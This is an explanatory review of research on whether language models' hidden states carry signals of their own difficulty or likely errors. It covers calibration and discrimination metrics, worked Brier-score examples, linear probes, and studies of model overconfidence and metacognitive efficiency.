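# Partial self-monitoring in language models: can internal signals of difficulty support weak calibration?

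## The hypothesis, and what calibration means

Partial self-monitoring is a language model's limited use of signals about its own processing to guide what it reports or does. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Systems such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training. They write with the same fluency whether they are right or wrong, so a reader often cannot tell a sound answer from an invented one. If something inside the model differs between right and wrong answers, and the model uses that difference when it states how sure it is, its stated confidence should carry some information about its accuracy.

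The hypothesis predicts only weak calibration, meaning that a model's confidence carries some information about its accuracy and is roughly right on average, but is still unreliable for any single answer. It does not require the model to have an inner life. The hypothesis has several parts, and some could be true while others are false.

### What a language model computes

A model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer recomputes the list at every position, using the lists at that position and earlier positions. The list for one position at one layer is called a hidden state and usually holds thousands of numbers. The model uses the last layer's hidden state at the final position to compute a probability for every token that could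 come next. A sampling procedure picks one of these tokens and adds it to the text, and the calculation runs again.

There are several ways to measure how sure a model is. Token probability is the probability the model gives to each piece of text it produces. Verbal confidence is the confidence it states in words or numbers when asked. The model produces both from its hidden states, which may contain information that neither measure captures. Researchers look for this information by training a probe, a small and usually linear classifier that predicts a property from the hidden states.

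A base model is trained only to predict text. Given a question, it continues the text the way similar texts tend to continue. Post-training turns it into an assistant, partly by showing it good answers and often by rewarding outputs that people or automatic checks prefer. The two kinds of model behave differently when it comes to confidence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) cites strong evidence that base models are typically calibrated on the next token. When they give a token a probability of 70%, it comes next about 70% of the time. On a multiple-choice question answered with a single letter, this amounts to calibrated confidence in the answer.

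Calibration is harder to measure on open questions, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Nakkiran's group sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated on this measure too. Post-trained models often were not, and neither were base models that wrote out their reasoning first. This is a reason to consider base and post-trained models separately.

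### Five premises

The hypothesis says that a model trained only to predict text may come to carry internal signals that differ between its right and wrong answers, and may use them when it expresses confidence. Taken apart, it makes five claims:

1. The model's hidden states differ between answers that will turn out right and answers that will turn out wrong.
2. Part of that difference concerns the model, and not only the question.
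3. The difference tracks correctness.
4. Training on text produces it.
5. The model uses it in its reports or choices.

The claim about hidden states could be true of a model even if the other claims are false. Its hidden states might encode that a question is long and obscure. Everyone gets more of these questions wrong, so a probe could use that information to predict errors without detecting anything specific to this model. Or the states might encode how strongly the model favors one answer, which doesn't help when it strongly favors a common mistake. A signal might also satisfy every premise except use, if it is present in the hidden states but the model reports 95% confidence in every answer.

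How well hidden states predict correctness can depend on which answers are compared. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examines models that run their text through the same layers several times. Early in the reasoning, hidden states did little to improve predictions of correctness across questions once the baseline included question difficulty, but they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question. A single figure for how well a probe predicts correctness would not have shown this difference.

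### Measuring calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. Answers given with 70% confidence should be right 70% of the time. Calibration is a property of a collection of answers and doesn't identify which of them are wrong. Discrimination is how well a confidence signal ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever numbers it uses. Servajean and Servajean (2026) give an extreme case in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, where somebody who puts 100% on every correct answer and 99% on every incorrect one discriminates perfectly but is very overconfident.

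Researchers mostly use three scores, each calculated from a confidence value and a right-or-wrong verdict for every answer. Expected calibration error groups answers into bins by stated confidence, then averages the gap between mean confidence and actual accuracy across bins, weighted by bin size. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. The Brier score, for which lower is better, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

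Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. An internal signal, either high or low, splits the questions into two groups of 500. The model gets 350 right (70%) in the high group and 250 right (50%) in the low group. The signal is weak, because half the answers it marks as doubtful are right and 30% of those it marks as safe are wrong.

A model that is right 60% of the time would be perfectly calibrated if it ignored the signal and said 60% every time, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about constant confidence in general. The model's calibration error would be zero, and its Brier score would be 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

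If the model instead assigns 70% to the high group and 50% to the low one, calibration is still perfect and the Brier score falls to 0.23. The AUROC compares each right answer with each wrong one, which gives 600 × 400 = 240,000 pairs. In 87,500 of them, the right answer is in the high group and the wrong one is in the low group. In another 115,000, both are in the same group, so these pairs count half. The AUROC is therefore (87,500 + 57,500) / 240,000, or 0.604.

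If the model instead reports 95% for the high group and 85% for the low group, the order does not change, so the AUROC stays at 0.604. But the model is now overconfident by 25 percentage points on the high group and 35 on the low group, for a calibration error of 0.30. Its Brier score is 0.3225, which is worse than that of the model that always reports 60%, even though its confidence distinguishes the two groups and the other model's does not. The last row of the table adds a model that reports higher confidence for the group it gets right less often.

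| What the model says (high group / low group) | Calibration error | AUROC | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 60% | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 70% / 50% | 0 | 0.604 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 95% / 85% | 0.30 | 0.604 | 0.0925 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.3225 |
| 50% / 70% | 0.20 | 0.396 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Reliability, resolution and uncertainty are the components of a split of the Brier score that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973. It takes a few lines of algebra, which *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out. Take a group of answers with stated confidence p, of which a fraction q are right. The average squared error in the group is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², and this equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Write b for the overall share of right answers. Averaged over groups, the piece q(1 − q) equals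 b(1 − b) minus the average of (q − b)². So:

Brier score = average of (p − q)² − average of (q − b)² + b(1 − b)

The first term, reliability, is the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy in each group, averaged over the groups. Despite the name, a larger value is worse. The subtracted term, resolution, measures how much actual accuracy differs between groups, and the stated confidences do not appear in its formula. The last term, uncertainty, depends only on how often the model is right, and equals the score of a forecaster who always states the model's average accuracy.

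Resolution does not depend on the values of the stated numbers, so the model that says 95% and 85% has the same resolution as the model that says 70% and 50%. The model with the signal backwards also has the same resolution. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case, in which a forecaster who always states the exact opposite of the truth has the highest possible resolution and the worst possible reliability. AUROC does depend on the signal's direction, which is a good reason to report it alongside resolution.

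The split also shows how accurate the stated probabilities must be for a weak signal to be useful. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) gives the condition that resolution must exceed reliability. In the example, resolution is 0.01, whose square root is 0.1, so the signal's benefit is gone if the stated probabilities miss the true frequencies by ten percentage points. A model that gave 80% and 60% would score 0.24, the same as if it had no signal.

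### Where the idea comes from

The question took roughly its present form in 2022 with *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic. It tested base models with up to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), starting with multiple-choice questions. When the prompt listed the options with letters, the probabilities that the largest models gave to the letters were well calibrated, and calibration improved with model size. But replacing one option with "none of the above" hurt both accuracy and calibration.

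They then had the models judge their own answers. After a model answered a question, they showed it the question and its answer in a new prompt and asked whether the answer was true or false. They called the probability it assigned to "true" P(True). With no examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and stayed near 50%. With twenty examples, it became reasonably calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were right far more often than answers in general. The examples mainly improved calibration and did much less for AUROC. In the terms of this report's worked example, they improved how the model turned its signal into probabilities but added little to the signal itself.

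In a further experiment, the group gave the model an extra output and trained the whole model to predict, from the question alone, what share of thirty sampled answers would be right. They called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". After training on trivia questions, it reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included helpful information, although the model had not seen this kind of help in training. For a question about which state set up a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when a Wikipedia article containing the answer was placed before the question.

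On other kinds of task, the trivia-trained version could rank well and still be poorly calibrated. On arithmetic, its AUROC was a high 0.928, but its Brier score was 0.194. Training on arithmetic and other tasks as well raised the AUROC only to 0.987 but cut the Brier score to 0.042, so the trivia version's main weakness on arithmetic was calibration rather than ranking. On LAMBADA, a test of completing the last word of a story passage, the trivia version also ranked poorly, with an AUROC of only 0.606, and it gave low scores to nearly everything.

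Kadavath's group tested whether P(IK) might measure how hard a question is for anyone. They took two models of the same size and design, trained on different text, and compared their P(IK) on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. On the 650 questions that only model A got right, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On the 826 that only B got right, B averaged 0.477 and A 0.408. Each model was somewhat more confident than the other on the questions that only it got right, but the gap was only about six points. In a second test, they trained each model to predict both its own successes and the other's. Starting from B helped in predicting B's successes, but the choice of starting model made no difference in predicting A's.

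This is encouraging for the premise that the signal concerns the model, but hardly decisive. The P(IK) results also come from models that researchers had trained, with labelled answers, to predict their own success. They show that the information is available to learn from, but not whether a model uses it without such training. *Internal experience machines*, a reading list on introspection in AI, places this work at the start of research on what models can tell about themselves, alongside that of Lin, Hilton and Evans, who in the same year trained GPT-3 to put its uncertainty into words. It calls the calibration of later models "weird" and "jagged".

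### From a signal to the right number

Part of the hypothesis follows almost automatically from the worked example. If a signal's values go with different rates of success, even slightly different ones, we can replace each value with its success rate. Reliability is then zero, resolution is above zero, and the Brier score beats that of a constant guess. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* shows that resolution is the variance of these success rates. Any informative signal can therefore support weak calibration once somebody has mapped it to the right numbers.

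The mapping can be simple and require few labelled answers. *Pinocchio* (2026) describes a method for estimating a language model's uncertainty without access to its internals. Its estimates initially had a calibration error of 0.271. Fitting a simple S-shaped curve to about 100 labelled answers, a technique called Platt scaling, reduced the error to 0.050. AUROC did not change, because the curve rescales the estimates without reordering the answers. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), Gemma3-1B, a small open model from Google, stated near-total confidence on a set of science questions while its accuracy was close to chance. Platt scaling cut its calibration error from 0.687 to 0.030.

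But a mapping cannot add information that the signal lacks. In the same experiments, the larger Gemma3-12B answered 89.2% of those questions correctly, but the AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.509, where 0.5 is chance. A curve fitted to that confidence could do little more than assign every answer the model's average accuracy. A mapping also does not always transfer to new subjects. When *Pinocchio* was tested on whole subject areas missing from its training, refitting the curve restored its calibration but not its lost discrimination.

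In all these cases an outsider with an answer key supplied the numbers. Probes that predict errors also depend on an answer key, because researchers fit them to labelled answers. It is therefore much easier to show that a model has a usable signal than to show that the model has learned how likely an answer is to be correct at each level of that signal. Psychologists have met the same problem in people. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) distinguish between the processes that tell right judgements from wrong ones and the mapping of the result onto a probability scale, and remark that learning this mapping "has received relatively little attention".

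*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence of how well a recent model can predict its own success. In August 2026, the researchers had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis. It was to pick only those where it thought its chance of success was 50% or more, and to state a probability for each. The model then tried to settle them. An audit removed problems that were unclear or had already been settled at the time of the forecast, leaving 87. The model's average forecast for these was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). The AUROC of its forecasts was 0.714. It solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70.

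The Brier score was 0.351, well above the 0.25 that comes from saying 50% every time. It splits into reliability of about 0.267, resolution of about 0.010 and uncertainty of about 0.093, calculated from the results that Khaitan and colleagues give for five bands of confidence. The resolution is as small as in the worked example, but the stated confidences are much further from the actual success rates. A forecaster who had known the overall success rate in advance and said 10% every time would have scored about 0.09.

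These figures are limited evidence because there were only nine successes, and in some cases one argument resolved several related problems. The model also chose the problems using its own forecasts, which concentrates the test on the part of the scale where its overestimates tend to fall, though a well-calibrated forecaster would still have passed. The study does not identify the source of the ranking. The model may have registered something about its own chances, or it may have recognised which conjectures looked easy, as a good mathematician could.

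Other recent tests show large differences in calibration between models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6-sol stated 90% to 100% confidence in almost all its answers. Its stated confidence was about 98%, but it was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its confidence more widely and came close to calibration on the easier version of the test. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which asks models for probabilities on multiple-choice questions, Brier scores ran from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Raw Brier scores also favor models that are right more often, so they don't measure calibration alone. Claude Opus 4.6 was, if anything, underconfident, and newer models were not always better calibrated.

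Some of the poor calibration seems to come from post-training. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) say that base models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that later training harms calibration, even where it improves accuracy. They suspect benchmark scoring, because most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing. They also checked the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that none reported calibration.

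But later training can distort a model's probabilities without removing the information behind them. When Kadavath and colleagues tested a model trained with human feedback, its calibration looked very poor. A single adjustment, a temperature of 2.5, which flattens all the probabilities by the same rule, largely repaired calibration on three different tests. This could not have worked if the training had destroyed the signal. They warned that heavier training might do damage that no such correction would undo. *BaseCal* (2026) goes further and recovers calibrated confidence from the hidden states of post-trained models, using signals from their base models as a guide. If these results hold generally, an assistant's overconfidence is weak evidence that it lacks an internal signal, because it may have the signal and still produce the wrong probabilities.

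### How much of the available information reaches the report

AUROC has its own weakness as a measure of self-monitoring, because it depends on how good the model is at the task. Someone who guesses blindly between two options has no evidence for telling lucky guesses from unlucky ones. A person or model with better evidence for its answers can also use that evidence to judge whether they are right. A higher AUROC may therefore reflect more skill at the task rather than more skill at self-assessment.

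Psychologists handle this with signal detection theory, which separates an observer's ability to distinguish two things from their bias towards one answer. For a task with two options, such as deciding whether a review is positive or negative, they calculate a sensitivity called d′ from the rates of hits and false alarms. They then estimate meta-d′, the sensitivity an ideal observer would have needed to produce the confidence ratings actually given. The ratio meta-d′/d′ measures metacognitive efficiency. Fleming and Lau explain that a ratio of 0.7 means 30% of the evidence available for the decision was lost by the time of the confidence judgement.

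Servajean and Servajean applied the ratio to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged the sentiment of a sentence, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" was missing, with at least 10,000 trials for each combination of model and task. Efficiency ranged from about 0.65 to about 0.90, below the ideal in every case. The measures disagreed in one comparison, where Mistral on speech and writing had a lower AUROC than DeepSeek on sentiment but a higher efficiency, which means that DeepSeek had better evidence but used a smaller share of it.

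The ratio has limits. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) tested 17 measures on human data and judged none of them perfect; many still depended strongly on task performance. Most of the measures apply only to tasks with two choices, whereas people mainly ask language models open questions. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) argues that the ratio is not well defined for open questions, because there is no two-way decision from which to compute d′. Forcing the data into a two-choice format pushes the ratio towards 1 regardless of how the model behaves.

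Cacioli instead uses a measure from information theory, the share of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right that is removed by knowing the confidence. This share is about 3% for the two-valued signal in the worked example. For four open models of seven to nine billion parameters answering trivia questions, with token probability as the confidence, it ranged from 15% to 30%. It was highest for Llama-3-8B, a base model. If that model answered only the half of the questions on which its token probabilities were highest, its accuracy would rise from 47.8% to 74.0%. The same policy raises accuracy by ten percentage points in the worked example.

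These numbers depend on correct marking. An earlier version of the study reported that confidence was more informative in less accurate models. A later check against human judgements showed that the automatic marker had rejected 53% of one model's correct answers, largely because the model put them inside long sentences. With better marking, the pattern weakened on one set of questions and disappeared on the other.

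Efficiency measures quantify how much information about correctness a model's confidence contains, but they don't identify where that information comes from. A model could score highly by detecting which sentences any reader would find ambiguous. Servajean and Servajean say explicitly that they are not claiming their models monitor themselves, and Cacioli describes token probability as a measure of fluency.

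## What processing difficulty is inside a model

A probe that predicts a model's errors may be detecting difficulty, which can mean several things. The hypothesis concerns processing difficulty, which is how likely the model's own processing of a question is to fail. The most direct measure is how often the model fails over repeated attempts at the question. Researchers also measure difficulty by how hard people find the question, how much the model's answers vary, whether the model can retrieve a fact it has stored, and how much it writes before answering. These measures often correlate, but each is known to diverge from the others in some cases, so a probe trained on one is only indirect evidence about the rest.

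### Five meanings of difficulty

Test designers usually estimate how hard people find a question with item response theory, which separates the difficulty of the question from the ability of the person answering it. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) sets out the simplest version, the Rasch model. The probability that person j answers question i correctly depends only on the person's ability θ and the question's difficulty b:

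P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_j − b_i))

The chance of a correct answer is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 73% when ability is one unit higher. Researchers who lack test results to estimate difficulty from use expert ratings or response times instead. *m2sv* (2026), a test in which models match a map to a street-level view, measures difficulty by the median time several people needed.

The Rasch model assumes that more able people do better on every question, but that the order from easiest to hardest is the same for everyone. If a language model shared that order, how hard people find each question would rank the model's failures as well as any other measure could.

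A problem that defeats most students can be easy for a model that has memorised it. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the opening of well-known mathematics problems. From the first 60% of each problem in the MATH-500 set, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, and it gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of problems, the Qwen model completed none. Given 80% of the text of problems from the AIME, a contest for strong American school students, it completed 17 of the 30 from 2024 but only five of the 30 from 2025.

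A model's success rate on a question is the probability that a sampled answer is correct. Researchers estimate it by sampling K answers and taking the fraction that are correct. This estimate depends on the sampling settings and, when K is small, on luck. If the model gets a question right half the time, the standard error is 0.22 with five answers and 0.07 with fifty.

The spread of a model's answers can be measured without an answer key, usually as entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of samples that give each distinct answer. A wide spread implies a low success rate, because at most one of the competing answers is right, but a narrow spread doesn't imply a high one. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied questions on which a model's main answer is wrong and fifteen further samples all repeat it. Because the samples agree, entropy is zero, although the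 model practically always fails these questions. In four models, entropy separated ordinary errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. For the repeated errors, the AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, which is near chance or worse.

When a model answers a factual question wrongly, it may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it but failed to retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) distinguishes these cases by the model's behaviour. It counts a fact as encoded if the model can supply it when shown the Wikipedia text that leads up to it. It counts a fact as known if the model can answer four questions about it, with two phrasings in each direction (for example, which venue hosted Oasis's first gig, and which band played its first gig at that venue). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts but could not directly recall about a quarter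 to a third of them.

Success rate alone can't reveal this difference, because two questions may both have a success rate of zero when the model has stored the answer to only one of them. The difference matters in practice because reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that reasoning models had stored but could not recall directly, and far fewer of those they had not stored. Retrieval also depends on the form of the question. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse, but reversing a question did not make it harder when the model only had to recognise the answer among several options.

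The amount of computation a model spends on a question depends mostly on how much it writes, because each token takes roughly the same amount, so researchers count reasoning tokens. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) tested this measure in *Performative Thinking?* using mazes, where they could define difficulty exactly as the number of steps that A*, a standard search algorithm, needs. They trained a small model from scratch to write out the steps of A* before giving a path. On mazes like those in its training data, the length of its reasoning roughly followed the difficulty. On grids with no walls, it found a valid path in five of 100 cases and sometimes wrote until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

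This model had learned to imitate a search procedure, so it may be a poor guide to commercial reasoning models. The evidence on those models is mixed. In *m2sv*, Gemini 3 Pro wrote more on the examples that people found harder. Small Qwen models fine-tuned on the task wrote almost the same amount on every example, although fine-tuning had made them more accurate.

### How to build a linear probe

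Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, tried to predict whether a model would succeed before it had written anything. Their procedure is typical:

1. **Label the questions.** The model answers each question several times, and a program checks the answers against a key. The label is either the success rate or a yes-or-no verdict, such as whether the most common of five answers is right.
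2. **Collect hidden states.** The researchers put each question into the model's chat format and run the model over it once. They save the hidden states from every layer at the last few positions, which hold formatting tokens that open the model's reply. These tokens are the same for every question, so any difference between their hidden states comes from the text before them.
3. **Fit the weights.** For one layer and one position, the probe multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight and adds up the results, written w·h. If the label y is a success rate, ridge regression finds the weights that minimise Σ(y − w·h)² + α‖w‖². If the label is yes or no, logistic regression converts w·h into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^−w·h), and finds weights that make the observed labels likely, again with a penalty on large weights.
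4. **Choose a layer and position.** The researchers repeat the fit for every layer, every candidate position and eight values of α. They keep the combination that does best on a separate set of validation questions.
5. **Test once.** They score the chosen probe on questions that played no part in fitting or choosing it.

A probe usually has more weights than training questions, so without the penalty it could match every training label and still fail on new questions. One dataset, for example, had only 640 questions to fit thousands of weights. The chosen layer and position can also score well by luck, which is another reason to test the probe on new questions. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH problems, the AUROC fell from 0.891 in validation to 0.846 in the test. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on AIME problems, at its highest reasoning effort, it fell from 0.761 to 0.286.

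A probe's score also needs a baseline. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) predicts from the last token of the prompt whether a model's code will pass its tests. The probe's average AUROC over 50 random splits was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. To keep the probe from simply using prompt length, the procedure first removes the part of each hidden-state value that length predicts linearly. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) does the same with reasoning length, for both the hidden states and the difficulty labels. Passing these checks still doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds.

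### Probes for human difficulty

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes on 60 open models to predict the difficulty of 500 questions from each of three sources: AMC, a mathematics contest for secondary-school students; Codeforces, a programming competition site; and GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. The difficulty scores came from human results for AMC and Codeforces, and from other language models' attempts for GSM8K. The researchers repeatedly fitted each probe on four fifths of the questions and tested it on the remaining fifth. The best probes reached a Spearman rank correlation of 0.88 on AMC, 0.81 on Codeforces and 0.58 on GSM8K, where 1 means the predicted order of difficulty is exactly right and 0 means it is no better than random.

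Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models encode human difficulty better than difficulty for language models, but they test the two on different problems. The labels for language models come from GSM8K, where the problems are all fairly easy, so there is less variation to rank. Those labels also describe the failures of other models, which may differ from those of the model under study. Each figure is the best result across many layers and positions, selected on the same test folds used to report it, so it is somewhat optimistic.

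The AMC score depends little on the model. It was 0.839 for Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a base model with 0.5 billion parameters, and 0.884 for the best model, which has 70 billion. Models so different in ability must fail on very different sets of questions, yet human difficulty can be read from both almost equally well. Most of this signal therefore can't be about a model's own chances of answering correctly.

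*Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compared a probe with simpler measures on DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems with difficulty ratings. In three models of seven or eight billion parameters, the probe's correlation with the ratings was 0.82 to 0.87, against 0.18 to 0.60 for the entropy of the model's first output token and 0.00 to 0.25 for the number of tokens the model wrote. But when the researchers controlled for entropy, prompt length and topic together, the probe's correlation fell to between 0.10 and 0.43, so much of what it had found overlapped with these simpler properties.

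Even so, a probe for human difficulty can be useful. In *Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier*, Yoon, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained one to tell the easiest MATH problems from the hardest, then used it to decide how many answers a model should sample before taking a majority vote. With Gemma3-4B on MATH-500, the method used about five samples per problem instead of 40, and accuracy was 70.0% instead of 67.6%. Human difficulty is a reasonable proxy for difficulty for the model when questions range from very easy to very hard.

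If a model used this information to decide how much to compute, changing it should change how much the model writes. Three groups have tried this by altering the model's internal activity, with conflicting results:

- Lugoloobi and Russell pushed Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B towards "hard" and got longer answers. Pushing it towards "easy" shortened them and improved accuracy, largely because the model stopped repeating itself until it ran out of space.
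- Lee and colleagues strengthened the components of Qwen2.5-7B that respond to hard problems and weakened those that respond to easy ones. Answers to the easier problems became 3–15% shorter.
- In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026), a similar push moved the probe's reading but left the length of the reasoning unchanged.

### Probes for the model's own success

Lugoloobi and colleagues had labels for both human difficulty and difficulty for a model on the same 2,975 AMC test questions, which allows a fair comparison. They estimated the success rates of two Qwen2.5-Math models from 50 answers per question, enough to make the model labels fairly precise. Probes predicted human difficulty with correlations of 0.85 and 0.87, but predicted the models' success rates with a correlation of only 0.64.

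The group also trained a baseline that used only the words in each question, giving rare words more weight. It scored 0.72 for predicting human difficulty and 0.47 for predicting the model's success rate. The larger Qwen model's hidden states therefore added 0.15 to the score for human difficulty and 0.17 to the score for success rate. The model's success is harder to predict overall, but the hidden states improve on the baseline by about the same amount in both cases.

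They then ran GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort, with the same weights and the same AMC questions. The model reasoned for longer at each higher level.

| GPT-OSS-20B on AMC questions | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions right, by majority of five answers | 60.3% | 77.8% | 83.7% |
| Human difficulty: correlation, probe | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Own success rate: correlation, probe | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
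| Own success rate: correlation, words only | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Majority answer right: AUROC, probe | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 |
| Majority answer right: AUROC, words only | 0.692 | 0.649 | 0.625 |

Human difficulty could be predicted from the hidden states at every effort level, but the model's own success became steadily harder to predict as effort increased. The success probe's predictions also became less correlated with the human difficulty scores, from about 0.65 at low effort to about 0.45 at high effort. At every level, the probe predicted the model's failures better than the human scores did, so the hidden states held some information about failure that those scores lacked. Another model's hidden states might predict the same failures, so this information may not be private to GPT-OSS-20B.

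A signal of this strength can still save money. The group used probes to choose among five combinations of model and reasoning effort for each MATH problem, weighing predicted success against cost. This method matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at high effort and cost about 70% less.

### Why longer reasoning makes success harder to predict

Part of the reported decline comes from a very small test. Averaged over three sets of mathematics problems, which did not include AMC, the probe's AUROC for GPT-OSS-20B fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort. Most of the drop comes from AIME 2025, where the AUROC fell from 0.731 to 0.375. At high effort the model got 28 of that set's 30 problems right, so the 0.375 depends on how the probe ranked two failures. On the 5,000 MATH test problems, the AUROC did not decline (0.848 at low effort and 0.855 at high effort). Without AIME, the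 average falls only from 0.81 to 0.77. The AMC result is much more reliable because it comes from nearly 3,000 questions.

The same two failures explain why the signal seemed to recover when Lugoloobi and colleagues used a small neural network as a probe, which can detect patterns that a weighted sum misses. At high effort, the network's average AUROC was 0.76, and they suggest that the signal had survived in a nonlinear form. But the network outperformed the linear probe only on AIME. It did worse on MATH and GSM8K, and its correlation with the success rate on AMC was only 0.11.

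The labels are probably one cause of the decline on AMC. As a model improves, its success rates approach 100% and their real variation shrinks, so chance accounts for more of the differences between labels, especially because the group sampled only five answers per question from GPT-OSS-20B. If the model has a 90% chance of answering each of two questions correctly, its measured success rates on them will still differ more than half the time, and no probe could predict that difference. The words-only baseline, which doesn't use hidden states, fell by a similar proportion, as we would expect if the target had become harder to predict.

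Human difficulty also becomes a worse guide to the model's failures. At low effort, GPT-OSS-20B tends to fail where students fail, so a probe can do fairly well by using human difficulty, which is easy to find in the hidden states. At high effort, the model solves many of the problems that students find hard, so human difficulty helps the probe less. Lugoloobi and colleagues stress that the model writes more on problems people find hard, even when it solves them reliably. This is consistent with the explanation above, but it can't by itself explain the weaker probe, because the probe uses hidden states from before the model writes this text.

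The failures that remain after reasoning may also be harder to detect from a model's internal signals. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) compared the same Qwen3 weights with reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning cut the average share of problems that a model mostly failed from 36.9% to 13.6%. But when the model was still wrong, it was more likely to repeat the same wrong answer. On MATH-500, the chance that two wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter model agreed rose from 0.379 to 0.509. Agreement between wrong answers increased in all ten comparisons of model size and dataset. Tan and colleagues found that probes on hidden states detect repeated errors less well than errors that vary. They probed finished answers from models that were not reasoning models, so the link to GPT-OSS-20B is only plausible.

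An early reading is also limited because the model has passed over the question only once when the probe reads the hidden state. At high effort, the model may go on to write thousands of tokens, and whether it finds the step that solves the problem may depend on that later work. Even a nearly certain outcome can therefore be impossible to predict from the hidden state before the work is done. The later work does not necessarily make the outcome more random, since Calderon and colleagues found that models became more consistently right on the same question when they reasoned.

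If this is a large part of the problem, prediction should improve once reasoning starts. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, found that after only a few reasoning tokens, hidden states predict the eventual outcome well. David also warns against comparing early and late readings directly, because only long answers reach the later positions, and these come disproportionately from hard questions. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a probe reading hidden states 48 tokens into the reasoning predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for surface features of the text so far. But the test included only 45 wrong answers, and question difficulty may account for much of the probe's advantage.

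## How chance and visible text can pass for an internal signal

A probe can predict whether an answer is right even if the model has not assessed it. When each hidden state contains thousands of numbers and there are only a few hundred questions, some pattern will fit the labels by chance. The probe may also use the wording, length or format of the text, which anyone could read without access to the hidden states. Evidence for an internal signal has to rule out both explanations.

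### Luck in small samples

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tests several probes on Llama-3.3-70B, one of which reads 49,164 numbers for each answer. Five of the paper's six datasets contain about 500 answers, with 400 used for training. With so many more weights than answers, a probe can fit even random labels. Testing on new answers exposes most of this overfitting, and a shuffled-label test checks the rest of the procedure. Researchers randomly reassign the right-or-wrong labels, retrain the probe in the same way and score it on held-out answers. If the score is still well above 0.5, the procedure is creating a false signal.

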